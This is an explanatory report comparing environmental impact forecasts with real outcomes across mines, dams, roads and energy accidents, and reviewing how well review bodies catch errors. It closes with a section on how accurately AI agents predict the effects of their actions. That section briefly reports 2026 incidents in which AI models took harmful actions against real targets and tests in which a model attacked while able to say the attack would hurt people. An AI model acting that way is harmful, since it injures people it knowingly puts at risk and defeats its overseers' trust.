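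Any project already running faces the same pressure. Before approval, officials can compare a mine with no mine. But when Mt. Milligan ran short of water, they had to choose between letting it take more from the surrounding area and leaving an expensive mill idle. An AI agent can also run into an obstacle halfway through an approved plan and propose a different one. It can usually stop and wait for a new forecast with far smaller losses than a mine would have, unless it has already done something it cannot undo.

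## What do the forecasts leave out?

Auditors have rarely found a harm that forecasters left out entirely, but most audits were poorly suited to finding omissions. Culhane's US audit found only one harmful effect that the forecasts hadn't mentioned at all. Other researchers have found harm at distant quarries, from accidents that forecasters had listed but hardly examined, and in forests that people cleared after a mine or road opened.

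### Why omissions looked rare

To find omissions, Culhane's team held 120 interviews with people who knew the 29 projects, about four per project, according to his chapter in the Environment Canada volume. The team learned of three effects that the writers had not anticipated, two of them minor and beneficial. Another five effects appeared in the statements, but the writers had understated them so badly that Culhane did not count them as anticipated. Four of the five were harmful, and in one case the agency had flatly denied an outside comment that predicted the effect.

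The one harmful omission was in Tacoma Harbour, Washington, where dredging stirred toxic substances back up from the bottom. Nobody suspected this until later studies showed the sediment was toxic. Without those studies, the team would probably have found no harmful omissions.

Interviews like these can easily miss problems because people who know a project well have often worked on it. They may not hear about damage elsewhere and may be reluctant to volunteer their own agency's mistakes. The team preferred projects with about five years of results, but some were newer. For example, builders finished the Newington Forest houses in 1982, and the team did its fieldwork there in 1983. A slow change in groundwater or an animal population could go unnoticed in so short a time.

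An effect also needed very little coverage to count as mentioned. The 29 statements covered 188 kinds of impact, many in a sentence or two. Three of the five badly understated effects got so little mention that the team overlooked them when it first listed the forecasts.

The Western Australian audit was better suited to finding omissions because it started from impacts that had occurred. Of those impacts, 14 percent were unexpected, while Culhane's eight unanticipated or badly understated effects were only 3 percent of his total. Even so, Morrison-Saunders could count only impacts that somebody had noticed.

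### Distant effects and missed connections

The Aberdeen team, whose audit is in the same Environment Canada volume, found impacts that the British statements had left out. Most were secondary effects, caused by related activities away from the project site. The team's example is the extraction of aggregate, the sand, gravel and stone used in building. An oil terminal needs a great deal of it, and the quarry that supplies it may damage a landscape far from the terminal. Even if the quarry has its own permit, nobody may have weighed that damage when deciding whether to build the terminal.

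A few of the omitted effects were direct, and the writers had identified each factor but had not connected them. For example, one chapter of a statement might describe the warm water that a factory will discharge, and another might describe a shellfish bed, without anyone asking whether the water will reach the shellfish. Culhane observed that a different specialist covers each type of impact, so every chapter can be correct while the statement misses an effect.

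Forecasts also omit harms when the baseline survey is incomplete, because nobody will forecast harm to a species that surveyors never recorded. An opinion essay in the environmental magazine Ensia (2018) describes a housing project in Panama whose assessment listed 12 common bird species. A bird expert surveyed the same area and found 121, including several rare and threatened ones.

That may be an extreme case, but in *Environmental impact assessment in Brazilian Amazonia*, Ritter, McCrate and colleagues (2017) also criticised how assessments there measure biodiversity. They found this weakness in all three large projects they discussed, according to the environmental news site Mongabay (2017). For one project, the surveyors had probably missed rare species that live nowhere else.

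### Four accidents

Accidents are a hard test of what a forecaster thought to include. In another chapter of the Environment Canada volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee compare forecasts with outcomes at four US energy projects. They chose projects that had impact documents, at least one accident, and monitoring afterwards. Projects selected this way can't show how often forecasters overlook accidents.

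At West Hackberry in Louisiana, the US government stores crude oil in underground caverns. The forecasters considered fires but paid more attention to spills during transport. They expected only localized fires, based on experience at other oil facilities. They also judged the risk of injury to workers to be very small and did not examine it further.

In September 1978, a crew was removing pipe from a well when a seal slipped and oil flowed to the surface. The vapour caught fire, killing one worker and seriously injuring another. The well released 72,000 barrels of oil, and the fire burned for six days. Crews recovered about 52,000 barrels, but the accident damaged vegetation in the surrounding marsh. Hunsaker and Lee concluded that neither impact statement would have led a reader to expect a fire to have these effects.

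The forecast for the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was much closer. In 1976, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that if a large break drained the reactor's cooling water, people within 50 miles would receive a total dose of 1,100 person-rem (the sum of each person's dose in rem). After the accident in March 1979, several groups' estimates of the actual dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900.

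Part of this agreement may be luck. The commission had assumed a single large break with no other failures. In the real accident, closed valves blocked the emergency water supply, a relief valve stuck open, and operators turned off pumps that were cooling the reactor.

The commission had also called such an accident improbable, yet it happened within 14 months of the reactor receiving its operating licence. Regulators then required changes to make another accident less likely, though one accident cannot prove that the commission's judgment was wrong. Hunsaker and Lee add that a worst-case forecast might have led to better radiation monitoring, which could have reduced later disputes about the size of the dose.

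Forecasters for the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline predicted that a spill on land would kill plants and cause the frozen ground to thaw and erode. The prediction was too pessimistic for two of the three spills that Hunsaker and Lee examined, where some plants grew back. At the third, most of the heavily oiled area was still bare a year and a half later.

The forecasters had considered oil spills but had not foreseen damage from the cleanup. Workers trampled the oil-soaked soil and ruined its structure, and in one case the cleanup harmed the tundra at least as much as the oil did.

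The Dow Parcperdue well in Louisiana, which brought up brine and gas, did less harm than predicted. The assessment's worst case, a blowout at twice the planned flow, never happened. The forecasters also warned that a leak of drilling mud could leave the soil unable to support plants. The mud pit's lining was torn for about a year, but the soil was not seriously contaminated, and the operators later used the mud to improve the soil. Brine from another pit did contaminate soil, as predicted, and the operators had to replace that soil. Hunsaker and Lee credit the mild outcome mainly to an experienced crew.

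They concluded that forecasters sometimes list the right accident but then analyse a different one. That conclusion depends partly on when they checked the forecasts. They noted that the Alaska forecasters had studied tanker spills in port in more depth than spills on land. In 1989, after that check, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground soon after leaving the pipeline's terminal and spilled far more oil than all three land spills combined.

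### When forecasters rule an effect out

At Newington Forest, HUD considered stray bullets from the neighbouring firing range but said there was "no possibility" of them. That claim is easy to audit because a single stray bullet would disprove it. For a reviewer, though, it may be worse than an omission, which the reviewer could notice and ask about. A reviewer who reads that stray bullets are impossible may assume that somebody has checked.

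Denying a risk also removes the reason to plan a safeguard. The range belonged to a prison and police academy, and the people who hit the houses in 1983 were military police. If HUD had said that overshooting was unlikely as long as the shooters were competent, a reviewer could have asked who else used the range. After the shooting, a federal court had to intervene.

Small risks add up over the years, as they do across a mine's many safeguards. If the chance of a stray bullet hitting a house were 5 percent each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one hit in 30 years would be about 79 percent.

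### Effects that build up across projects

Forecasts for individual projects can leave out cumulative effects, which come from several projects acting together. Suppose a river already carries 4 units of a pollutant, the legal limit is 10, and three new mines will each add 3. Each company can correctly forecast that its own mine would raise the level to 7. With all three mines, the level will be 13, but none of the forecasts shows that the river will exceed the limit.

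Effects can also interact, doing more or less harm together than the sum of what each does alone. For example, fish might survive slightly warmer water or a little pollution, but not both. Singh and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the 68 statements in their international sample considered such interactions. Another 15 percent considered effects that simply add up. In 53 percent, the writers described a method for assessing cumulative effects without saying how the effects might combine, and in the remaining 28 percent they reported results with no method.

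None of the 68 statements proposed extra safeguards against cumulative effects. One likely reason is that a company can usually control only its own site. Only a regulator or another public body can limit the total from all three mines on the river, and it would need a forecast of that total.

### Effects beyond the site boundary

The Amazon provides some of the best evidence on effects outside a project's boundary, but people often quote it loosely. The Ensia essay makes several claims about dams, mines and roads there, most of them based on sound studies that support narrower conclusions.

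According to the essay, assessments of large dams in the Brazilian Amazon have underestimated the flooded area by 65 percent on average. This figure appears to come from a satellite study of just two dams, Santo Antônio and Jirau, on the same river, which Mongabay's *Study* (2017) describes. The forecast was about 529 square kilometres, but the reservoirs covered 870 by 2015. The flooded area was therefore 65 percent larger than forecast, so the forecast was 39 percent below the actual area.

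The forecasters considered only Brazil, but the water also spread into Bolivia. Including Bolivia raises the total to 898 square kilometres, 70 percent above the forecast. Leaving out Bolivia accounts for only 28 of the 369 square kilometres of error. The rest arose because the forecasters underestimated the spread within Brazil, which they had considered.

For mines, the effects outside the boundary were much larger. In *Mining drives extensive deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon*, Sonter, Herrera and colleagues (2017) studied 50 large mines. They matched each square kilometre near a mine with one that had similar soil, legal protection, elevation, and distance to roads and rivers, but was more than 100 kilometres from any mine. Between 2005 and 2015, areas up to 70 kilometres from the mines lost significantly more forest than the matched areas.

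People cleared 37,830 square kilometres of forest in this zone, and the researchers attribute 11,670 square kilometres (31 percent) to mining. Only 983 square kilometres of the clearing attributed to mining was inside the mining leases, so a forecast limited to the leases would have left out more than 90 percent of it. Likely causes of the clearing outside the leases include new roads, growing towns, and demand for charcoal to make iron.

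Matching cannot rule out every other explanation, because many of the mines are near places where people were already clearing forest, and the matched areas may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. About half the mines received their first licence before 1980, so the study measures an effect that current assessments do not systematically consider, not errors in 50 particular forecasts.

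Mining often increases deforestation outside a mine's boundary, but not always. *A pantropical assessment of deforestation caused by industrial mining* found higher deforestation near mines in 18 of 26 countries. Sonter and colleagues point to an iron-mining region outside the Amazon where companies reduced clearing by conserving the land next to their leases. A reviewer should therefore ask for a forecast of clearing outside the boundary, but cannot assume that the clearing will always be large.

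The essay also says that 95 percent of Amazon deforestation occurs within 5.5 kilometres of a road. *Roads, deforestation, and the mitigating effect of protected areas in the Amazon*, by Barber, Cochrane and colleagues, originally gave that figure for land within 5.5 kilometres of a road or 1 kilometre of a river. Their map included more than 190,000 kilometres of unofficial roads. Settlers can extend the road network far beyond a mine, which helps explain how the mine can affect forest 70 kilometres away. The result does not prove that roads caused all the clearing, since people also build roads to reach land they already want to clear.

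A current dispute in Brazil is over how far from a road forecasters should look for its effects. The government wants to rebuild the BR-319 highway through the Amazon. The Ensia essay reports that an assessment for a 900-kilometre Amazon highway, evidently this one, predicted no net increase in deforestation, while independent analyses suggested up to 390,000 square kilometres of deforestation by 2050. Mongabay's *In the Brazilian Amazon, a road project drives the threat of deforestation* (2021) reports that researchers in a later study warned of 170,000. Nobody yet knows which forecast is closest. But deforestation around the road had already risen by 25 percent after the government showed interest in restarting the work, so some of the effect may have begun before any permit.

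In 2025, the environmental licence for the BR-319 highway was still pending, and the transport ministry planned a separate study of the land within 50 kilometres of the road on each side. Fearnside (2025), in *Brazil's BR-319 Highway licensing accord as a gateway to destruction*, considers this better than the usual practice but still too narrow. State governments plan other roads that would connect to the highway, and Fearnside, a long-standing critic of the project, counts them as part of the highway's impact.

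The government has also announced a forest protection plan alongside $75 million for the highway, according to SEJ's *Brazil's $75 Million Highway Through Amazon Fuels Deforestation Concerns*. *BR-319*, another critique of the project, reports that the government approved an earlier highway, BR-163, on the basis of a similar programme, and that the road then became a major centre of illegal clearing.

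### Searching for omissions with a matrix

None of the British statements that the Aberdeen team audited used an explicit method for finding impacts. The researchers thought a simple interaction matrix would have helped. This is a table with the project's activities along the top and features of the environment down the side. For each cell, the forecaster asks whether that activity could affect that feature. With 20 activities and 30 features, the forecaster has 600 questions to answer, most of them quickly.

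The main advantage is that nobody has to think of the connection first. If "discharge of warm water" is a column and "shellfish" is a row, the forecaster will reach the cell where they meet, even if different specialists supplied the two entries. The Aberdeen researchers did not test how many omissions a matrix would have prevented, but we can work out roughly how it would have handled the cases above:

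| Omission or error | Would a matrix have helped? |
|---|---|
| Direct effects whose parts nobody connected | Yes, if both parts were on the lists |
| Damage at a distant quarry | Only if the list of activities included the supply of materials |
| Trampled tundra after an oil spill | Only if the list included emergency cleanup |
| Toxic sediment in Tacoma Harbour | It would have raised the question, but someone had to test the sediment |
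| Stray bullets at Newington Forest | No, because HUD had already asked the question and answered it wrongly |
| Forest clearing far from a mine | Probably not, because the mine acts through roads and settlers |
| Three mines polluting one river | Only if the list included other companies' mines |

A matrix therefore misses anything missing from its two lists, and people who overlook a quarry when writing a statement may also leave it off a list. Forecasters could reduce this problem by starting with lists of what went wrong at similar projects. They would also need to list maintenance, accidents and repairs, since the West Hackberry fire began during routine work on a well.

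Chains and combinations of effects are harder to cover. Checking how each pair of the 20 activities might jointly affect each of the 30 features would add 5,700 questions. A causal diagram is more practical for following a chain, such as when a mine leads to a road, the road brings settlers, and the settlers clear forest. Singh and colleagues found that only three of their 68 statements documented using such a causal model to decide which effects to study.

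## Which kinds of review caught errors?

Reviewers often find gaps in environmental impact statements, but hardly anyone has checked whether their corrections made the forecasts more accurate. The best-documented reviewer is the Commissie mer, an independent commission in the Netherlands. It found that essential information was missing from 62 of the 68 statements it reviewed in 2025, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). We cannot tell from this how many forecasts were wrong or how many projects changed.

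Studies of review often mix up better documents, better forecasts and better decisions. Suppose a reviewer notices that a mining company has not modelled the groundwater. If the company adds a model, the document is better. If the model correctly predicts that a well will become polluted, the forecast is better. If the agency then requires a treatment plant or refuses the permit, the decision is better.

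A thorough document may have no effect on the decision. Field parties for the Pacific railway surveys of 1853 covered more than a million square miles. Jefferson Davis, the secretary of war, recommended the southernmost route, which would have benefited the southern states. Thompson and Wetzel report in the Environment Canada volume that the dispute lasted more than a decade. Politicians then chose a route that the surveyors had not included among their alternatives.

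### Comments from other agencies and the public

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to comment in writing on other agencies' major projects. But these comments cannot block a project, because the agency in charge writes the final environmental impact statement and makes the decision.

One of the effects that Culhane's team found badly understated shows the weakness of this arrangement. An EPA commenter predicted the effect, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which was proposing the project, flatly denied that it would happen, but it did. The review caught the error before the decision, but the Corps was free to reject the correction.

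Successful comments are much harder to find in an audit. If the Corps had accepted the EPA's prediction, it would have added the effect to the final statement, and Culhane's team would have credited the Corps with the forecast. An auditor who reads only final statements sees mostly the comments that failed to change them. To measure how often comments help, researchers would have to compare drafts with final statements and then with outcomes. They would also have to count the commenters' false alarms, because one correct prediction doesn't show how often the EPA was right.

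Members of the public sometimes notice errors that officials miss. In 2017, Australia's environment department approved a development with conditions that referred to one another by the wrong numbers. A "concerned citizen" pointed this out a year later and the department corrected it, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). The bird expert who found species missing from the Panama assessment caught a more substantial error. Outsiders like these may know a place better than the consultants do, but they are useful only if they can see the document and somebody has to answer them.

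### Courts

Courts can force an agency to respond, but they mostly check whether it followed the law and explained its reasoning. A US judge normally asks whether the agency considered an effect, not whether its forecast will prove right. The district court and the Montana Supreme Court disagreed about the Black Butte mine before anyone could compare its forecasts with results. ANAO reports that Australian courts have overturned decisions because officials had not complied with the environmental act, which is also evidence of faulty procedure.

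Court review also comes late in the process. The *Verslag van een mondeling overleg* (2026) records a June 2026 meeting at which members of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, questioned the state secretary for the environment, Bertram, about the quality of impact statements. Senator Kluit complained that serious gaps often become a reason for a court to reject a project at the very end. Bertram agreed that late mistakes are hard on everyone. Asked about penalties, Bertram replied that the sanction is having to redo the work if a court finds fault.

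The threat of a lawsuit may make writers more careful, but it can also make them defensive. *Milieueffectrapporten in Nederland* (2020), a study for the Dutch government by the engineering consultancy Arcadis, reviewed ten years of research on the country's system of environmental impact statements. Some of that research found that authorities used the statements to cover themselves against legal risk, which made the text more legalistic and less informative. Arcadis considered comparing the quality of statements with court rulings but decided the task was too large for its study.

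### What has changed since 2025

US courts have had less room to reject an impact statement since the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* in May 2025. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. An appeals court had rejected the federal agency's statement of more than 3,600 pages, partly because the agency had not properly analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

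The Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on what to study and in how much detail. It also held that the agency did not have to assess the effects of separate projects, such as new oil wells, and that a flawed statement can justify overturning an approval only if the agency might have decided differently without the flaw.

A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the same court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what an ambiguous law means. The two rulings are compatible because a consequence forecast is largely a judgement about facts, and judges leave most of those judgements to the agency.

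The ruling on separate projects matters because forecasters already tend to leave out such effects, as with the quarry that supplies an oil terminal or the settlers who follow a mining road. Opponents can still raise them, but an agency that ignores them is now less likely to lose in court. Forecasts may not get worse as a result, since nobody has shown that the stricter court review made them more accurate.

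Public comment has also become weaker. In April 2025, the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its government-wide rules, which had required agencies to publish draft statements for comment. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and some, including the Interior Department, no longer have to publish a draft. The law still requires them to invite comments when they announce that they will prepare a statement, but there is no forecast to correct at that point, so outsiders can only suggest what to study. Agencies must still consult other federal agencies with relevant expertise, so the change mainly affects the public.

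The European Union may also speed up its reviews. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed shorter deadlines for decisions and responses. The Dutch Commissie mer warns in its *Position paper milieuomnibus* (2026) that the proposal could lower environmental protection and even cause delays. The Dutch commission has a stake in this, since its own reviews take time.

### How the Dutch commission works

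The Commissie voor de milieueffectrapportage, or Commissie mer, is an independent body that the Netherlands established by law about forty years ago. It sets up a working group of experts for each case. In 2024, 164 experts contributed to 155 opinions, according to its *Jaarverslag 2024* (2026). The authorities deciding on the projects had to request 54 of those opinions and requested the other 101 voluntarily.

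Before anyone writes the statement, the commission can advise on which effects and alternatives to study, as it did 56 times in 2025. Once the statement is ready, the commission checks whether it contains the information needed to give the environment full weight in the decision. The commission is not allowed to advise on whether to approve the project, so an authority can accept that a statement is incomplete without having to accept that the project is bad.

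Some of the gaps the commission finds are missing consequences. For example, The Hague was planning how to heat its neighbourhoods without natural gas. The commission pointed out that if the city chose heating-only systems, residents would probably buy air conditioners as summers grew hotter, which would affect the surroundings and put more load on the electricity grid. The commission advised the city to study cooling as well. Someone using an interaction matrix could easily miss an indirect effect like this, because residents would cause it rather than the city.

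In another case, the government wanted to change the law to let the Borssele nuclear plant stay open after 2033. The minister proposed an extension of ten years, twenty years or an unlimited period, but engineers had not finished studying whether the plant could run safely for that long. The commission concluded in 2024 that the government could not yet justify any new closing date. It also thought it logical to weigh the need for nuclear power before changing the law, a view that comes close to advising on the decision itself.

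Formal independence does not protect a reviewer from pressure, or from suspicion of it. In March 2025, the newspaper Trouw published an accusation that the commission had toned down a report under pressure from Schiphol airport.

### How often it found gaps, and whether anyone repaired them

For years, the commission has found essential gaps in most statements. The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from *Monitoring mer 2021* (Onneweer, 2022), a study by the consultancy TAUW for the Dutch government.

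| Year | Statements reviewed for the first time | With essential gaps | Revised versions reviewed | Still with essential gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 70 | 47 (67%) | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| 2019 | 48 | 44 (92%) | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| 2020 | 53 | 42 (79%) | 18 | 8 (44%) |
| 2021 | 87 | 79 (91%) | 18 | 12 (67%) |
| 2025 | 68 | 62 (91%) | 17 | 14 (82%) |

The other years look similar. In 2022, 42 of 46 statements had essential gaps, and in 2024, only 8 of 25 revised versions were complete.

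Most incomplete statements never come back to the commission. From 2018 to 2021, it found gaps in 212 statements but reviewed only 76 revised versions, of which 44 were complete. It therefore confirmed a repair for roughly one in five incomplete statements. The figure is approximate because some revisions belonged to statements from earlier years, and some statements from 2021 came back later. If the 19 complete revisions in the table for 2018 all belonged to that year's statements, 28 of 70 statements, or 40 percent, had gaps with no confirmed repair. In an earlier exchange with the Eerste Kamer, the government rejected a similar figure, 42 percent, for statements with serious gaps that remained or might have remained.

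Authorities may still repair a statement without asking for a second review. Onneweer reports interviews about 20 such statements from 2021. The authorities said they had followed the commission's advice fully in 12 cases, partly in four and not at all in four. Nobody checked these answers against the documents. TAUW, which conducted the interviews, had written two of the 20 statements, although it sent interviewers who had not worked on them.

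Where the authorities followed the advice fully, they mostly added information to the statement. In 11 of these 12 cases, this gave them no reason to change the plan. In the other, the advice showed that the plan would break legal limits, so the authority had to change it. That one case in 20 is the clearest example in the Dutch studies of a review improving a decision.

Of the eight cases where authorities rejected at least part of the advice, five concerned nitrogen pollution. In four of those five, they followed the rest of the advice but thought the extra research on nitrogen would take a lot of work and not change the decision. They may have been right, but they decided this before seeing the results. Some interviewees also feared that a second critical opinion would look bad and make it harder to go ahead with the project. Publishing a reviewer's findings can therefore discourage people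 from submitting a corrected version for another review.

### When the authority disagrees with the reviewer

The commission judges which gaps are essential, and authorities often dispute its judgement. Royal HaskoningDHV interviewed 12 officials for *Onderzoek naar oorzaken van het ontbreken van essentiële informatie in milieueffectrapporten* (2024), and eight named disagreement with the commission as an important cause of the many incomplete statements. Interviewees also mentioned complicated subject matter and a lack of time. Many of the 37 respondents to a separate survey said that authorities did not see enough value in the statements or lacked the knowledge to judge them.

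The consultancy asked only the authorities, who have a reason to blame the commission's standards rather than their own work. It also had trouble finding participants and did fewer than the 25 interviews it had hoped for. Few of the officials thought politics or the lack of early advice had caused the gaps.

About two-thirds of the people Arcadis interviewed saw gaps as a normal part of producing a statement for a complex decision. On this view, the first version is a draft that the commission's opinion helps the authority finish. This view would be more convincing if more of the finished versions passed. Many of the statements also cover broad plans rather than single projects. In 2021, 47 of the 87 were for plans alone. Forecasts for plans are often abstract because the authority has not yet chosen what to build.

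When nine in ten statements fail, the verdict alone is of little use to the decision-maker. A missing map and a missing safety study both count as essential gaps, so the decision-maker has to read the opinion to learn how serious the problem is. But a lower failure rate would not necessarily be better, because the commission could achieve it by relaxing its standards.

### Does review lead to better decisions?

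Most of the effect of assessment on Dutch decisions seems to come before the statement is finished. The earlier research that Arcadis reviewed found that authorities and companies choose a less damaging option in advance because they know they will have to report its effects, and that the statement itself rarely changes the direction of the decision. These findings rest mainly on surveys and interviews, and people may overstate how much a procedure influenced them. Arcadis also warns that little is known about how good the final decisions are, and that a good statement can precede a bad decision or the reverse.

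If this account is right, an auditor who compares the draft with the final plan will underestimate the value of review, because harmful designs that a company drops before submitting anything don't appear in the record.

A fair test would compare similar projects with and without independent review. The Netherlands created an opportunity for one at the start of 2024, when it stopped requiring authorities to ask for an independent review of statements for complex projects. Aartsen (2026), then state secretary, told the senate in *Antwoord op Nader overleg toezeggingen Milieueffectrapportage* that the ministry was comparing the two years before the change with the two years after it, and promised to send the results in autumn 2026.

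The comparison will be difficult because authorities now choose which project statements to submit. They may send the ones they are proud of or the ones they are worried about. Either way, the commission's figures from before and after this change will cover different kinds of statement. The country also has no central register of all statements.

Review was already voluntary for some projects in 2021, and the figures for these projects suggest how much review could disappear. The commission received six statements for them, while the authorities that answered Onneweer's survey reported another 20 that they had not submitted. At most 23 percent therefore had an independent review, and the true share was probably lower because only about half of the authorities answered. Voluntary requests had also fallen earlier, when the commission started charging for its opinions, although Arcadis could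 not conclude that the quality of statements fell as a result.

Many projects never reach the stage where a commission could help. In the same survey, authorities reported 896 preliminary checks of whether a project needed a full statement, and required one in only 15. Most of the other projects may well have been harmless, and developers often skip the check and write a full statement when a project has obvious effects. But if a preliminary check misses an effect, no expert review follows to catch it.

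### Checklists and internal checks

A quality checklist is cheaper than a panel of experts. The reviewer marks whether the statement covers each required item, such as a baseline, alternatives and a monitoring plan. Reviewers can find missing chapters this way, but not wrong numbers.

Australia's experience suggests that agencies do not always apply their own lists. The environment department has guidelines for the conditions it attaches to approvals, such as stating who must act and how inspectors will check. ANAO examined 43 approvals from July 2015 to June 2019 and found that 34 of them (79 percent) had at least one condition that broke the guidelines or contained a clerical error. The guidelines ban "should" because it is ambiguous, but a separate search found it used inappropriately in another 20 approvals.

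The department's staff also sent draft conditions to an internal compliance office for a second check. The office recorded feedback on 174 of the 197 sets of conditions approved after July 2016, but ANAO still found errors in 23 of the approvals that had received feedback. Either the office missed the errors or staff did not act on its comments, and the records do not show which.

The 79 percent figure is the share of approvals with at least one fault, not the share of projects that harmed the environment. A wrong cross-reference counts the same as a condition that nobody can enforce. The faults still matter because conditions are the main result of an Australian review. By June 2019, the government had approved 1,050 proposals that needed full approval and refused 11.

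### After approval

Vague approval conditions can make it impossible to establish later that a forecast was wrong. In 2017, the Australian department approved a tourism and housing development in Cairns, close to trees where spectacled flying-foxes, a threatened species of bat, roosted. The developer had to ensure no "significant increase" in the number of young that the bats aborted or abandoned. The approval defined this as an increase that was "important, notable, or of consequence".

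Wildlife carers later reported finding 426 abandoned young and 334 dead flying-foxes. Australia's national science agency told the department that deaths were much higher than in previous years and that it knew of no similar reports from other roosts. Officials could not easily decide whether this broke the condition, because nobody had said how many deaths would be significant. After visiting the site, they found no evidence that directly linked the deaths to the development. The development may not have caused the deaths, but if the condition had included a numerical limit and a baseline, the department could have established whether deaths exceeded that limit.

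Reviewers can also find an error and then accept it. A developer in Queensland proposed to compensate for lost koala habitat by protecting land elsewhere. The benefit of such an offset depends on how likely the koalas were to lose that land without protection. Department staff concluded in 2015 that the developer had calculated this risk incorrectly and that the offset was inadequate. After long negotiations that involved the minister's office, the department accepted the offset.

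The developer then used that approval as a precedent for a second project. Staff again found the offset inadequate, but the department approved a modified version in 2018 to be consistent with its earlier decision. The approval document described the risk as "potentially overstated".

Nobody can correct a forecast after approval unless someone monitors the results. At the Dutch senate meeting in June 2026, Senator Van Aelst-den Uijl, drawing on years of experience in provincial politics, said that authorities rarely enforced the safeguards developers had promised. Bertram did not dispute this directly, but promised proposals for stronger enforcement that autumn. The Dutch Commissie mer's *Advies Gateway review* (2026) argues that assessment works well but that the environment is still under heavy pressure, partly because of poor enforcement and decisions made on other grounds.

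Dutch authorities do not often monitor and evaluate the effects either, according to *Onderzoek monitoring en evaluatie mer*, a study for Rijkswaterstaat, the national roads and waterways agency. Dutch statements contain a section on gaps in knowledge that should help the authority decide what to monitor, but it does not always lead to monitoring.

When people monitor outcomes, they catch errors that earlier reviewers could not have confirmed. In the Western Australian audit, forecasters had wrongly predicted or not expected most of the impacts that managers dealt with. This is the most direct evidence that any kind of review corrects mistaken forecasts, but it comes from a small number of projects. Monitoring also comes too late for some kinds of damage, which cannot be undone once they appear.

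The Netherlands combines monitoring with independent review for gas and salt extraction under the Wadden Sea, a protected coastal area. Expert committees examine the monitoring programmes and their results each year. In 2025, they reviewed the data for 2024 and recommended improvements or further steps for both activities. Unlike the reviewer of an impact statement, these committees have measurements to compare with the forecast.

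## How well do AI agents foresee what their actions will do?

AI agents usually predict the immediate response to a command correctly, and the best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as professional human forecasters. They are less reliable at judging their own work. In several incidents in 2026, AI models took harmful actions against real targets, and later tests showed that a model may attack even when it can say, when asked, that the attack would hurt people.

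This evidence comes from benchmarks, tournaments, trial tasks and incident investigations. None of it is an audit of forecasts that agents submitted for approval.

### Predicting the response to a command

Forecasts of what a command will do are easy to check, because an agent can run the command and see the result within seconds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked such forecasts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer.

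The team searched the model's written reasoning for turns in which it predicted how the computer would respond, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the actual response in meaning. The model was right in 69.9 percent of these turns. The team then trained the model on records of earlier sessions, rewarding it for predicting what came next. Its accuracy rose to 78.3 percent, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 33 to 40 percent.

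In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages to the list because it did not recognise the address. Before the training, the model predicted that the server would choose a delivery route before checking the recipient, so the model kept changing the routing until it ran out of time. After the training, the model predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients and completed the task.

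The 78.3 percent covers only the turns in which the model wrote down a prediction. Its unstated expectations may have been better or worse. The same is true of the predictions in the environmental audits that nobody could check. The model also took different paths through the tasks before and after training, so the predictions it made after training may have been easier.

An agent can also predict the computer's response correctly but miss the consequence that matters. A command that deletes a file usually prints nothing if it succeeds. An agent that predicts no output is right about the response, even if it didn't foresee that another team needed the file.

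Some responses are much harder to predict than others. In a separate benchmark, the Qwen team asked models to write out the full response to an action and graded its quality. The best score was about 70 for calls to software tools but only 38 for web searches. Tools often follow fixed rules, while search results depend on web pages that other people keep changing. Similarly, the Army Corps of Engineers correctly predicted the layers in a reservoir but misjudged how many ships would use a harbour.

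The models trained for this work sometimes limited their forecasts to what they could predict. For example, when a command would print random numbers, one model gave the format of the output without inventing the values. Few of the environmental statements were as clear about which part of a forecast was unknown.

### From one command to a whole plan

A plan may contain many steps, and small error rates add up. If an agent has a 78.3 percent chance of predicting each step correctly, and the steps are independent, the chance that it predicts all ten correctly is:

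0.783¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

At the model's accuracy before training, the chance of getting all ten steps right would be about 3 percent. To have a 90 percent chance, the agent would need to be about 99 percent accurate at each step.

The 9 percent figure underestimates the agent's chance of success, because the agent sees the response to each command before choosing the next. If it expects a program to install and gets an error message, it can try something else. Suppose it notices and repairs nine out of ten wrong predictions. The chance of an unrepaired error at each step is about 2.2 percent, and the chance of completing ten steps without one is about 80 percent.

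Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands a mail server may make five wrong predictions for the same reason and no wrong ones in its next task. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes it more likely that every prediction in a plan is correct. In the extreme case, where an agent predicts either every step of a plan correctly or none, 78 percent of its plans would have fully correct predictions.

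But feedback helps only if the error is visible and the agent can undo it. An agent may notice immediately that it has deleted the wrong database but have no way to restore it. If it deletes a table used only for a month-end report, it may see no error message.

Feedback also comes too late to help a reviewer who must approve the whole plan in advance. The Qwen team measured accuracy while the model could see the real results of all its earlier commands. An agent that writes a ten-step plan has to predict the tenth step from its guesses about the first nine. Its accuracy on later steps is therefore probably below 78.3 percent, although the team did not measure this.

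### Does better prediction lead to better action?

The Qwen team credits the improvement in task performance to better prediction. But training can change a model in other ways, and the team did not compare its model with one trained on wrong predictions. Che, Yan and colleagues made that comparison in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026).

The researchers trained several versions of a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. One version earned rewards for predicting what really happened after an action. Another earned rewards for predicting an observation from a different moment, which was the wrong outcome. A third received rewards at random. The researchers tested all the versions on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

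| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in a single attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| Correct observations | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Wrong observations | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% | 87% |

Training on wrong observations made the model much worse at prediction, but it completed tasks almost as often as the model trained on correct ones. Single-attempt success rose by 26 points, and correct observations account for less than 3 of those points when compared with wrong observations, or about 7 when compared with random rewards.

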